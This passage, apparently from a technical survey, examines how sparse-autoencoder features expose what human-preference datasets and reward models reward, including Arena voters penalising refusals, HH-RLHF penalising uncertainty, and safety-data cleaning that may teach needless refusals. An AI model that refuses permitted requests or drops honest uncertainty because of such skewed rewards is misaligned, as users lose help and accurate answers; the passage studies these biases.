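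Suppose the fit for feature 7 (clarifying questions) gives α = 0.4, β = −0.8 and γ = 0.3. For a pair with an average difference in length, A wins with probability σ(−0.4) = 40% if A asks the question and σ(0.4) = 60% if B does, a change of −20 points. If A is longer by one standard deviation, the probabilities are 48% and 67%, a change of −19 points. Averaged over all pairs, the change would be close to −20 points. The houseplant pair, one of the thousands used in this estimate, is consistent with a negative effect because B asked the question and A won.

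The −20 is the difference between an answer winning about 40% of the time when it asks the question and about 60% when its rival does, not a fall from 50% to 30%. The regression also holds length constant. Worked examples make an answer longer, so their estimated effect includes only what they add beyond the extra words.

These win rates are calculated from the features' activities, so they are only as informative as the features' descriptions. In a dataset of Reddit comments, the feature "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" has a change in win rate of +29 points, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" has a change of −10 points. The descriptions are too similar for a reader to tell which applies to a new comment. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs across the range of a feature's activity.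 In a case like this, reading the pairs is necessary to find out what the two features respond to.

### The choice of 32 features

Riggs and Brinkmann's SAEs had about a thousand times as many features as Movva and colleagues' did. Riggs and Brinkmann's had to represent every token of web pages and conversations, while Movva and colleagues argue that two answers to the same prompt differ in only a few ways. In a preliminary version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, 5–10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal that embeddings could predict.

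What's In My Human Feedback tested its choice of the number of features by training SAEs with 16, 32, 64 and 128 features on all seven datasets. The share of features that had a reliable description and did not duplicate another feature fell from 39.3% with 32 features to 29.2% with 128, and predictions of the votes did not improve.

The larger SAE has a smaller share of useful features but more of them in total, since 39.3% of 32 is 12.6 and 29.2% of 128 is 37.4. On Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, the number of distinct features rose from 24 to 72. Movva and colleagues describe the choice of size as a judgment call and chose 32 to balance coverage and readability. For an audit looking for unsuspected biases, the larger SAE seems better, although it produces more near-duplicates to read. A quality that matters in one pair out of a hundred barely affects overall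 prediction, but it may be exactly what a developer needs to know.

Movva and colleagues also report conflicting figures for distinct features. In their test of SAE size, 39.3% of 32 features, or 12.6, were distinct, but in a comparison with simpler methods, 18.0 of 32, or 56%, were. Both figures are averages over the same seven datasets, and neither was in the version released in October 2025. The full lists of described features contain 160 entries, or 22.9 per dataset, although the reported average is 19.6. Separate training runs or different cutoffs for calling two features duplicates could explain these gaps, which Movva and colleagues do not address. The best estimate is that WIMHF yields between 12 and 18 distinct, described features per dataset.

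### How much of the signal the features carry

If the features capture what annotators respond to, they should predict the votes. Movva and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which is the probability that the predictor gives A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For comparison, they fine-tuned a reward model with 3 billion parameters on each dataset and fitted a regression directly to the embedding differences. The last column shows the SAE features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

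| Dataset | Reward model | Embeddings | SAE features | Share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

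The 67% that Movva and colleagues report is the average of the five shares. Using the average AUCs instead gives (0.672 − 0.5) / (0.766 − 0.5) = 65%. The share varies widely between datasets. On Arena, a few features predict votes almost as well as a reward model does, but on Anthropic's data they capture less than half of its predictive power. A larger reward model would probably not have widened the gap much, since one with 8 billion parameters predicted 68.7% of Community Alignment votes correctly, compared with 68.6% for the smaller one.

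About two thirds of the average shortfall arises before the SAE is applied, because the embeddings already predict less well than the reward model. A better embedding might therefore help more than a larger SAE. The remaining third comes from sparsity. *SparseRM* describes a similar loss in a different setting. A reward model performed poorly when its only input was the activities of a few features, because so few of the numbers were nonzero.

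The regression also seems to use all 32 features, including those whose descriptions failed the fidelity test. If so, people can put less than 67% of the signal into words.

### Checks against people and simpler methods

WIMHF does not use the explanations that some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their preferences. For 5,000 of these explanations, a language model judged whether any of the four active features was related to the stated reason. It found a match for 60.4%, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. In one match, an annotator liked a cycling route because the list format made it easier to follow, and the active feature was about itemised lists. In a failed match, an annotator praised a plot outline for its structure, but the feature was about time management. The 27-point difference is good evidence that the features pick up things annotators notice. It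 is weaker evidence of what they prefer, because the judge had instructions to ignore direction, so an annotator who disliked the list would also have counted as a match.

Movva and colleagues took the ten strongest features from each of five datasets and kept the 47 that still predicted votes when all ten from a dataset were in the same regression. Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project then rated the descriptions of these features, which Movva and colleagues call a basic "sniff test". By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The raters judged whether a description made sense and was worth exploring, not whether it fitted its feature, and they saw only the strongest features.

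What's In My Human Feedback also tested whether the SAE was necessary by replacing its features with two alternatives and keeping the later steps the same. The first alternative was the 32 embedding numbers that varied most between answers. The second was the top 32 principal components, the directions along which the differences between answers vary most.

| Source of the 32 features | Mean fidelity | Features with a reliable description | Of these, distinct |
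|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Raw embedding numbers | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The SAE is clearly ahead, but part of its lead may come from the test. Movva and colleagues measure fidelity only on pairs where a feature is active. An SAE feature is zero on most pairs, so it is tested only on those where the difference is pronounced. Raw embedding numbers and principal components are almost never exactly zero, so their 300 pairs would include many with only a faint difference, which are harder to judge. Passing the fidelity test also can't be strong evidence that an SAE feature stands for a clean concept, because 12.7 descriptions passed for raw embedding numbers, and no one expects a single one of those numbers to stand for a clean concept.

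There is less evidence that the method is stable. Movva and colleagues reran it on Anthropic's data, once with a different random seed and once with an open embedding model. They matched each feature to the one with the most similar description in the other run and found the matches very close. However, they show only five matches for each comparison and give no overall score, and every feature has a nearest match even if nothing in the other run is similar. Some of the matches shown are loose. For example, they match "questions the user's intentions and motives" to a feature about expressing confusion or asking questions. The broad themes of refusing, deflecting and asking for clarification recur across runs, but the exact features may not.

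### What the method leaves out

WIMHF provides only the weakest of the four grades of evidence, and Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a feature influenced the annotators. The win rates control only for length, so if thorough answers usually have headings, annotators will seem to prefer headings even if they care only about thoroughness.

The method also ignores the prompt. It treats refusing to give a bread recipe the same as refusing to explain how to make a bomb, and the win rate averages over both. Movva and colleagues found that adding prompts to the embeddings raised the average AUC by less than 0.01, perhaps because readers can often infer the question from the answer, as when an answer begins by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000. On Anthropic's data, though, terms that combined the prompt with the answer raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. Taking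 the type of prompt into account when selecting features might help. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the general tool in this way, so that it selects features conditional on variables the researcher specifies. WIMHF's regression already includes length and could include such variables too.

Finally, Movva and colleagues used a language model to filter out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Correctness may decide most votes on those questions, and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The filter makes the remaining preferences easier to interpret, but it also means WIMHF cannot show whether annotators prefer wrong solutions with better formatting, a bias that RM-Bench was built to test in reward models.

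## What seven preference datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied their method to seven datasets, which differ in who wrote the answers and who chose between them:

- Arena holds the votes of visitors to its website.
- Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, holds choices by 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India.
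- HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, on which Riggs and Brinkmann's reward model was also based.
- PRISM holds choices by 1,500 people who talked with chatbots about values and contentious topics.
- The Reddit dataset pairs two comments on the same post and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred.
- PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, is a dataset for safety training. The version in the audit merges several judgments of each pair into one choice.
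- The Tulu 3 mixture has about 270,000 pairs in which, as Malik and colleagues describe, GPT-4o made the choice instead of a person.

Movva and colleagues dropped all conversations that were not in English, including the 66% of Community Alignment comparisons in other languages, so the findings below provide little evidence about how preferences differ between languages. All changes in win rate are in percentage points, with answer length held constant.

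### Why PRISM and Community Alignment measure different things

PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values, but the answers the annotators compared varied in different ways. In PRISM, preferences depend a lot on whether the model engages at all. An informative answer of several sentences has a win rate 44 points higher than a refusal or a brief acknowledgement, and three of the 23 described features concern whether the answer mentions being an AI or an assistant. In Community Alignment, the answers are fairly uniform in style, and the features concern content, such as luxury, food, tradition, community or the environment.

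Movva and colleagues attribute this to how each project produced its answers. For PRISM, 21 language models answered independently at a high temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote several answers at once and was instructed to make them represent diverse values.

The 21 models gave less variety of content than one model did because their default values are much alike, even though they differ in tone and in what they refuse. Zhang and colleagues tested this similarity with 60 everyday prompts and two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. The preferences of 15,000 people in five countries spread widely over both scales, but the English answers of all 21 models were almost all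 toward the secular and self-expression ends.

In sets of four independent answers from one model, only 15% of sets on average contained an answer with traditional values. When the researchers asked for four diverse answers at once, 60% did. A little arithmetic shows how hard it would be to close that gap by sampling more. If each independent answer has the same chance q of expressing traditional values, the chance that at least one of four does so is

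1 − (1 − q)⁴.

A coverage of 15% implies that q is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need 23 independent answers to reach 60% coverage. Having the model write the answers together works better because it can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. Raising the temperature is not a substitute, because Zhang and colleagues found that choosing tokens more randomly did not reliably produce more varied values.

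PRISM and Community Alignment also differ in their annotators, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sampling. Zhang and colleagues tested this effect more directly in a controlled experiment. They kept PRISM's prompts, had GPT-4o choose the answer closer to a given value, and changed only where the answers came from. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled answers beat the original model on that value at a rate close to chance, even when the answers came from 21 models. When one model wrote the answers together, the win rate rose to around 70–90%.

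### Where the datasets agree and where they conflict

Several datasets reward direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. On Community Alignment, concrete and practical suggestions raise the win rate by 36 points, while using prose instead of lists lowers it by 48. GPT-4o's choices in the Tulu mixture also favor structured formatting, with a 13-point penalty for answers that lack Markdown. The datasets don't fully agree on format, since a PRISM feature for answers without lists or steps raises the win rate by 5 points.

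Most other preferences depend on the dataset. Each dataset has its own SAE, so its features have no exact counterparts elsewhere. To compare five of the seven datasets, Movva and colleagues picked twelve general qualities and had GPT-5 mini judge which answer showed more of each in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and Arena but lower it on HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favour an informal tone, but on PRISM it lowers the win rate and has the largest effect of any quality tested. Reddit's users favour answers that are critical and stress negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavour them. Movva and colleagues chose the twelve qualities partly because they looked interesting, so these results show that some preferences conflict across datasets but not how common such conflicts are.

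The conflict over refusals matters most for safety. The figures below come from each dataset's own features, so their signs are easier to compare across datasets than their sizes.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | Complying |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | Complying |
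| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | Refusing |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | Refusing |

Developers often train on several datasets at once, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or change a model in unexpected ways. Suppose refusals win 35% of the time in one dataset and 67% in another, roughly what the Arena and PKU-SafeRLHF figures imply. If a reward model is trained on equal numbers of pairs from each and can't tell them apart, refusals win 51% of the time overall. The best-fitting reward for refusing is then ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04, which is close to zero. With three Arena pairs for every PKU-SafeRLHF pair, refusals win 43% of the time and the reward becomes −0.28. Whether the model favors refusing harmful requests would then depend on the relative sizes of the two datasets,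 which a developer may have chosen for other reasons.

This is the worst case, because a reward model also reads the prompt, so it can learn that jokes win in reply to a Reddit post and lose in reply to a medical question. Movva and colleagues did not train on a mixture to test this, but results from Malik and colleagues offer a hint. They trained reward models on the Tulu mixture, on another mixture called Skywork, and on the two combined. The combination gave the best average score on RewardBench 2 with each of the five smaller base models. On safety alone, though, it scored between the two separate mixtures with four of the five. With one model, for example, safety accuracy was 81.3% on Tulu, 90.4% on Skywork and 86.0% on both. Mixing can evidently improve the overall score while weakening one particular preference.

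Annotators within a dataset also disagree. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each feature's effect varies between annotators. Preference between paragraphs and lists varied by far the most. Although prose is the least popular quality in the dataset, they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer it. They then personalised that one feature using up to 16 conversations from each person. This only slightly improved predictions of the person's other choices, raising AUC by up to 1.1%, but a developer could adapt formatting this way without also giving people answers that match their politics.

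### Two signals that are easy to misread

HH-RLHF seems to penalize expressions of uncertainty. Answers that express uncertainty or deflect have a win rate 14 points lower, and answers that give direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question have a win rate 7 points higher. A reward model trained on these pairs might learn to penalize uncertainty even when it is honest. Movva and colleagues flag this risk and note that earlier research linked training on HH-RLHF to overconfidence.

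The full list of features suggests that annotators minded questions that only delayed an answer more than they minded questions that helped. Avoiding a generic "tell me more" has a change of +4, and specific details, including targeted clarifying questions, have a change of +6. The change for asking the user "why" is also positive. Some of these smaller effects may be noise, since only 15 of the 24 described features predict the choices reliably. The feature with the 14-point penalty combines two behaviours, since its description would fit both an assistant that admits it does not know a date and one that dodges an easy question.

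The penalty for deflecting also averages over harmful requests, where deflecting is often right, and harmless ones, where it is usually a failure. A reward model may learn to penalize deflection in both cases if doing so predicts the annotators' choices well enough, even if they didn't intend that rule. Their choices also do little to discourage confident mistakes. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* found that human preference scores cover most kinds of error fairly well but give too little weight to factuality.

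In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise the environment have a win rate 34 points lower. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer urged the user to rent or buy second-hand. Another, a beginner, wanted help building a website and got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

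The way Zhang and colleagues produced the answers probably contributed to this. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four answers were generated with an instruction to represent diverse values, which made values measurable, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. A model that has to express different values in reply to a question about websites will bring in themes the user never raised, so the instruction may have made those values look unpopular. Other features fit this explanation. Leaving out community ties raises the win rate by 20 points and leaving out technological solutions raises it by 19, while replacing practical details with cultural or spiritual reflections lowers it by 25.

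Irrelevance probably does not fully explain the penalty, because the penalty differs between annotators. On Movva and colleagues' scale, its mean is −0.28 and its standard deviation across annotators is 0.22. If the effects follow a normal distribution, as their model assumes, about 10% of annotators favour mentions of sustainability. The effect also varies significantly with country and with political views, so politics may affect the size of the penalty even if it does not explain why it exists.

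A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability when nobody asked about it, which would be reasonable. The risk for developers is that it learns to penalize them everywhere, even in answers to a question about cutting emissions. Movva and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. A developer could test a given reward model by comparing its rewards for environmental answers on relevant and irrelevant prompts.

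### What Arena's voters reward

On Arena, 7 of the 22 described features predict votes reliably, compared with 29 of 31 on Community Alignment. The features below include those with the largest effects.

| Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Leaves out sexual or intimate roleplay and descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| Cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 | 22% |
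| Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |

The preference for Markdown affects the most pairs, since the two answers differ in their use of Markdown nearly half the time. The 19 points exclude the effect of length, but if the models that write the best answers also format them the most, some of the 19 points come from answer quality. Most of the answers in Community Alignment came from the same model, so the large penalty for plain prose there makes it likely that many people do want the structure.

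The refusal feature has the strongest effect. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where it is most active and found that one model had correctly refused a toxic request while the other had complied. Voters almost always chose the model that complied. The preference for sexual content is partly separate. It remained when Movva and colleagues controlled for the refusal feature, and also when they removed every pair in which a language model detected an explicit refusal.

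Those explicit refusals made up 8.8% of the dataset, while the refusal feature is active on 16% of pairs. Even if it were active on every explicit refusal, almost half of the pairs where it is active would contain none. It may also respond to partial refusals or hedging. Anyone who acts on such a feature therefore has good reason to start with the pairs where it is most active, as Movva and colleagues did.

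### Flipping 1,000 votes

They ranked Arena's pairs by how strongly the refusal feature was active, took up to 1,000 from the top, and swapped the labels in each so that the refusal became the preferred answer. They then trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model on the altered votes and another on the original votes, and scored both on RewardBench 2.

In that benchmark's safety items, the right answer is a refusal and the three wrong ones comply, so guessing scores 25%. The reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, so it had learned to mark refusals down. With 1,000 votes flipped, the score rose to 46.2%. Changes in the other domains, such as mathematics and following instructions, were within the margin of error.

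This is a large improvement from a small change. The two Arena releases in the audit have about 240,000 votes in total, and even if filtering had removed three quarters of them, the flipped votes would be less than 2% of the rest. The result is also the strongest grade of evidence for a reward model, because acting on a feature changed what a newly trained model rewards. But the repaired model still judges safety poorly. The 21 leading reward models that Malik and colleagues list all scored at least 88% on the same items.

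The benchmark also tests only whether a reward model favors refusals too little, not whether it favors them too much. A reward model that preferred a refusal to every other answer would score 100% on safety, because the refusal is always the correct answer in that domain. The other domains would hardly reveal the problem, since they mostly compare good and bad attempts to answer. A developer would need harmless prompts with a needless refusal among the answers to find out whether the flips had made the reward model favor refusals too much.

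Movva and colleagues do not report comparing the SAE feature with a simpler way of choosing the 1,000 pairs, such as searching for stock refusal phrases. The experiment shows that the feature works well enough for choosing the pairs, but not that an SAE is necessary.

They also recalculated Arena's rankings with the same 1,000 votes flipped. Arena turns votes into Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale:

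P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is A's rating minus B's. A lead of 50 points means winning 57% of the time. After the flips, 16 of 30 models had moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The newer models near the top tended to lose the most, and Movva and colleagues suggest that these models refuse less often.

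Shifts of this size can't carry over directly to a public leaderboard. A gain of 112 points is equivalent to raising a model's win rate against the same opponent from 50% to 66%. For 1,000 changed votes spread over many models to have that effect, each rating must be based on a few thousand votes at most. The same changes would matter much less in a larger pool of votes. The recalculation does show that how a model handles a narrow group of requests can affect how good it appears overall.

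### What counts as a mistaken vote

In one sense, the votes that relabelling treats as errors were correct, because visitors asked for something and voted for the model that provided it. The votes conflict with a policy about what an assistant should write, but Arena's visitors never agreed to apply such a policy.

The examples that Movva and colleagues print are all requests for fiction, most of it sexual or grotesque. In one, the refusing model objected that a character was a minor, and few developers would want to reward compliance there. Another asks for a comic interview with a plane crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers, and many novelists would agree with the voters. By contrast, a sample safety item in RewardBench 2 asks how to build a tattoo gun at home. Malik and colleagues say they tried to be conservative where users might disagree about what a model should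 do, and people checked every safety item by hand. Movva and colleagues looked at examples with high activity but report no such check of all 1,000 flipped pairs, so some of the votes they flipped may have been sensible.

Swapping a label is also a stronger step than deleting the pair. Deletion would only stop the reward model from learning to dislike refusals in those cases, whereas a swap teaches it to like them. A swap is easy to defend for a developer with a clear policy, because the developer is responsible for the model's behaviour and may overrule a voter. It is harder to defend in Arena's ratings, which are meant to record what users prefer, because it counts a refusal as a win when the user voted against it. Leaving out the disputed votes, or publishing a separate safety score, would keep safety judgements out of the record of user preferences.

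Readable features help with this decision by making it visible. A developer can look at the pairs, decide where to draw the line and report how many votes they changed. But the feature only supplies candidates. Its activity measures how strongly two answers differ in refusing, not whether a particular refusal was justified.

### From the reward model to the policy

Movva and colleagues trained reward models on the altered votes but no policy, so they did not test whether a chatbot would become safer. There is good evidence that training on the original votes can make a chatbot less safe. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned a chat model with 13 billion parameters on different preference datasets. Some runs used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, and others used proximal policy optimisation (PPO),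 a reinforcement learning method that relies on a reward model. Higher scores on their safety benchmarks are better.

| Preference data | Method | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.8 |
| HH-RLHF | DPO | 93.1 |
| Arena, 2023 release | PPO | 79.4 |
| Arena, 2023 release | DPO | 67.3 |
| Arena, 2024 release | DPO | 58.1 |

The contrast between Arena and HH-RLHF matches the opposite signs of their refusal features. The damage was also smaller with an intermediate reward model than when the policy learned directly from the votes. A reward model's scores may therefore not accurately predict the size of the effect on a policy, even when they correctly predict its direction.

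Improvements to a reward model often fail to improve the policy trained with it. When Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on a wider mix of data, its score on the original RewardBench rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the policy tuned with it fell from 62.2 to 61.6. Similarly, Malik and colleagues found that reward models with average RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies when used for PPO.

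The relabelling result may carry over better than these, because the reward model started so low. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark can roughly identify the weakest reward models, and a model that marks refusals down nine times out of ten is a weak judge of safety. Relabelling would matter most in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Benchmark scores and best-of-N results had a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. The direct test for a tuned policy would be to repeat Ivison and colleagues' Arena runs with the 1,000 labels flipped and measure how much of the lost safety returns.

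## Safety features inside reward models: SAFER and SARM

Movva and colleagues found their refusal feature in text embeddings and used it to relabel Arena's votes. *SAFER* (first released in July 2025, revised in February 2026) instead looks for safety features in the activations of a trained reward model, then uses them to choose which preference pairs to drop before training another reward model. Several of the SAFER researchers, at the University of Science and Technology of China, also built SARM, a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of SAE features.

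### How SAFER selects 32 features

The researchers fine-tuned two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, as reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, a dataset for training moderation tools. They then trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, on activations from three quarters of the way through the reward model. Training used web text first, then the preference pairs. In the second stage they used only the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because language models tend to gather information about the whole sentence there.

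Write h⁺ for a feature's total activity over all preferred answers and h⁻ for its total over all rejected ones. The feature's contrast is

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across all features. Without C, a feature that was active only once, in a preferred answer, would get the highest possible contrast of 1. Suppose C is 400. A feature with totals of 3 and 0 then gets 3/403 = 0.007, while one with totals of 900 and 300 gets 600/1,600 = 0.375.

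The researchers ranked the features by the absolute value of their contrast and had GPT-4o rate the top ones from 1 (everyday queries) to 5 (unsafe content or refusal). They kept 32 features rated 5. On a random sample of 100 features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time and never differed from it by more than 2 points.

The ratings are good evidence that a feature relates to safety, but not of whether it responds to safe or unsafe answers. Feature 1472, which ranked first, has a contrast of 0.59, so it is at least 3.9 times as active in preferred answers as in rejected ones. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Preferred answers in a safety dataset are unlikely to do more of that than rejected ones, so the feature probably responds to answers that mention such material while declining to produce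 it. Conversely, feature 11702 is described as being about avoiding harm and promoting respect, but the researchers list it among the features that are more active in rejected answers, so it counts as a sign of an unsafe answer.

A small test suggests that at least one safety feature affects the reward. Feature 3389 responds to refusals and to discouragement of violence. When the researchers multiplied its activity by five, the preferred answers' rewards rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. The feature is nearly inactive in ordinary chat, so multiplying its activity changes little there, and the second result mainly confirms where the feature is active. Multiplying an activity by five may also push the reward model into states that no real answer produces. Setting the feature to zero would have been a fairer test of how much the reward normally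 depends on it.

### Dropping 4% of the training pairs

The 32 features give each preference pair a score. For each answer, the method adds up the activities of the safe features (P), subtracts those of the unsafe features (N), and divides by the number of tokens (n). The pair's score is the preferred answer's result minus the rejected answer's:

score = (P⁺ − N⁺)/n⁺ − (P⁻ − N⁻)/n⁻.

In an invented example, the preferred answer refuses to help with a fraud. Its safe features have a total activity of 6 over two tokens, so it scores 3. The rejected answer explains the fraud. Its unsafe features have a total activity of 8 over four tokens, and unsafe activity counts as negative, so it scores −2. The pair scores 3 − (−2) = 5. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the pair would score −5.

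A negative score means the preferred answer looks less safe than the rejected one. The researchers dropped between 2% and 10% of the pairs, starting with the lowest scores, and trained new reward models on the rest. For comparison, they dropped the same number of pairs at random or according to the gap in reward between the two answers. To check the ranking further, they flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. This lowered safety accuracy far more than random flips did and hardly affected chat accuracy.

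The accuracies below are for the safety section of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer, so guessing scores 50%.

| Pairs dropped | 1B model, 4% dropped | 1B model, average of five rates | 3B model, 4% dropped | 3B model, average of five rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | – | 94.86 | – |
| At random | 92.97 | 92.33 | 94.32 | 94.48 |
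| By reward gap | 92.84 | 92.57 | 94.46 | 94.74 |
| By safety features | 94.20 | 93.48 | 96.46 | 95.83 |

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 740 pairs in this section, so the gains at 4% are 14 more correct choices for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one. A model that gets 93% of 740 pairs right has a standard error of √(0.93 × 0.07 / 740), or 0.9 points. Part of this error cancels when two models are tested on the same pairs, but retraining adds its own variation. The 1B model's scores ranged from 91.22 to 92.97 after training pairs were removed at random, which should hardly affect them.

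The 4% results are also the best of the five removal rates. Averaged over all five, removal by safety features beat random removal by 1.2 points in the 1B model and 1.3 points in the 3B model, or nine to ten pairs. It beat both alternatives at every rate in both models, which would be unlikely by luck alone, but one of those wins is doubtful. For the 1B model with 8% of pairs dropped, one table lists the score as 93.38 and another as 92.86. The lower figure would put removal by safety features just behind removal by reward gap, at 92.99. *SAFER* does not explain the difference.

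The 96.46% score can't come from a single test of one model, because 713 correct out of 740 pairs is 96.35% and 714 is 96.49%. Most of the scores for the safety features have the same problem, but all ten scores for random removal correspond to a whole number of pairs. The researchers may have averaged several runs for their own method and used single runs for the comparison. That would make the averages more reliable than they look, but the paper doesn't mention averaging.

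The better reason for caution is that the result depends heavily on the settings. The researchers repeated the experiment on the 1B model with eleven variations, such as a different layer, a different SAE size or more safety features. These 55 runs averaged 92.85, about half a point above the model trained on all pairs. With 4% of pairs dropped, none of the variations reached 94.20. Allowing 32 active features instead of 64 gave 92.43, and allowing 128 gave 91.89. Ranking by safety features probably improves the data, but a developer who tried it would likely gain about one point rather than two.

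The researchers also ranked the pairs by GPT-4o-mini's ratings, without an SAE. This averaged 92.25 over the five removal rates, no better than random removal. The comparison favours the SAE features, but GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model, and a stronger one might have done much better.

### What a low score means

The researchers describe the dropped pairs as noise, and some of the examples they print are clearly mislabelled. In one, a user asked how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught. The preferred answer began to explain how, the rejected one advised against it, and the pair scored −2.28.

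In other examples, the annotators were right. In one pair, which scored −1.39, a user asked how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The preferred answer recommended dark and unsettling descriptions, while the rejected one refused to help with poisoning any living being. In another pair, a user wanted to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use. It scored −3.94 because the preferred answer helped and the rejected one called the request illegal. These pairs teach a reward model not to reward needless refusals, and their scores put them closer to removal than the average safety pair.

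The mismatch in feature 11702 may cause a different error. One of its examples is a request for a story that links offensive traits to a French accent. The preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected one was the story, yet the pair scored −1.30 even though the annotator chose the safer answer. The researchers don't give the cutoff for the lowest 4%, so the example pairs may have stayed in the training data. They also don't report how many of the roughly 4,100 dropped pairs had wrong labels, which they could have estimated by reading a sample of a hundred.

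RewardBench could show whether the cleaning made the reward models favor refusals too much. In 250 of its 740 safety pairs, the prompt is harmless but contains alarming words, and the right answer complies. In the other 490, the right answer refuses, so a reward model that always preferred the refusal would score 66%. The researchers report only the total, so a gain of 14 pairs could mean that the model correctly preferred the refusal in 20 more pairs and wrongly preferred it in 6 more. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether this happened, without further training.

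Like Movva and colleagues' refusal feature, the safety features respond to both justified and unjustified refusals. Dropping the lowest-scoring pairs therefore removes exceptions to the dataset's main pattern, and in safety data these include many of the cases that require judgment.

### A reward that is a sum of features

SAFER's features sit in the middle of an ordinary reward model, and the layers after them can combine them in ways that nobody can read. SARM removes those layers. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Community Alignment, trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, again using only the last token of each sentence. They deleted every layer above it and connected the SAE's features directly to the reward:

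r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … ,

where z is a feature's activity on the last token of the answer and w is its learned weight. They then trained the weights and the layers below the SAE on 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, keeping the SAE's encoder fixed. Zhang and colleagues published the work at the AAAI conference in March 2026.

Feature 58353, which GPT-4o linked to calculations and programming, has a weight of +0.000801. Feature 17289, linked to harmful actions and advice, has a weight of −0.000877. In an invented example where an answer has activities of 5 and 2 on these features, they would add 5 × 0.000801 − 2 × 0.000877 = 0.0023 to its reward. Zhang and colleagues give the weights but not how active the features usually are. A feature with a large weight contributes little if it is barely active, so the weights alone don't show which features matter most.

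The main advantage of this design is that we can calculate the exact effect of changing a feature's weight. Setting the weight w to zero changes the reward by −wz, where z is the feature's activation. Riggs and Brinkmann had to estimate these effects in GPT-J using gradients and then measure them with hundreds of extra runs, because many layers came after their features.

Zhang and colleagues used this to adjust how the reward model scores safety. They used SAFER's contrast to find the feature most strongly linked to safe answers, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the answers in RewardBench 2 again. Rewards for the right answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of all other rewards hardly changed. The formula guarantees that changing a weight can't affect an answer on which the feature is inactive, so the informative finding is that the feature was rarely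 active on other answers. RewardBench 2 hardly tests for needless refusals, so the experiment could not show whether the adjustment would also raise their rewards. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether accuracy improved.

### What the readable design costs in accuracy

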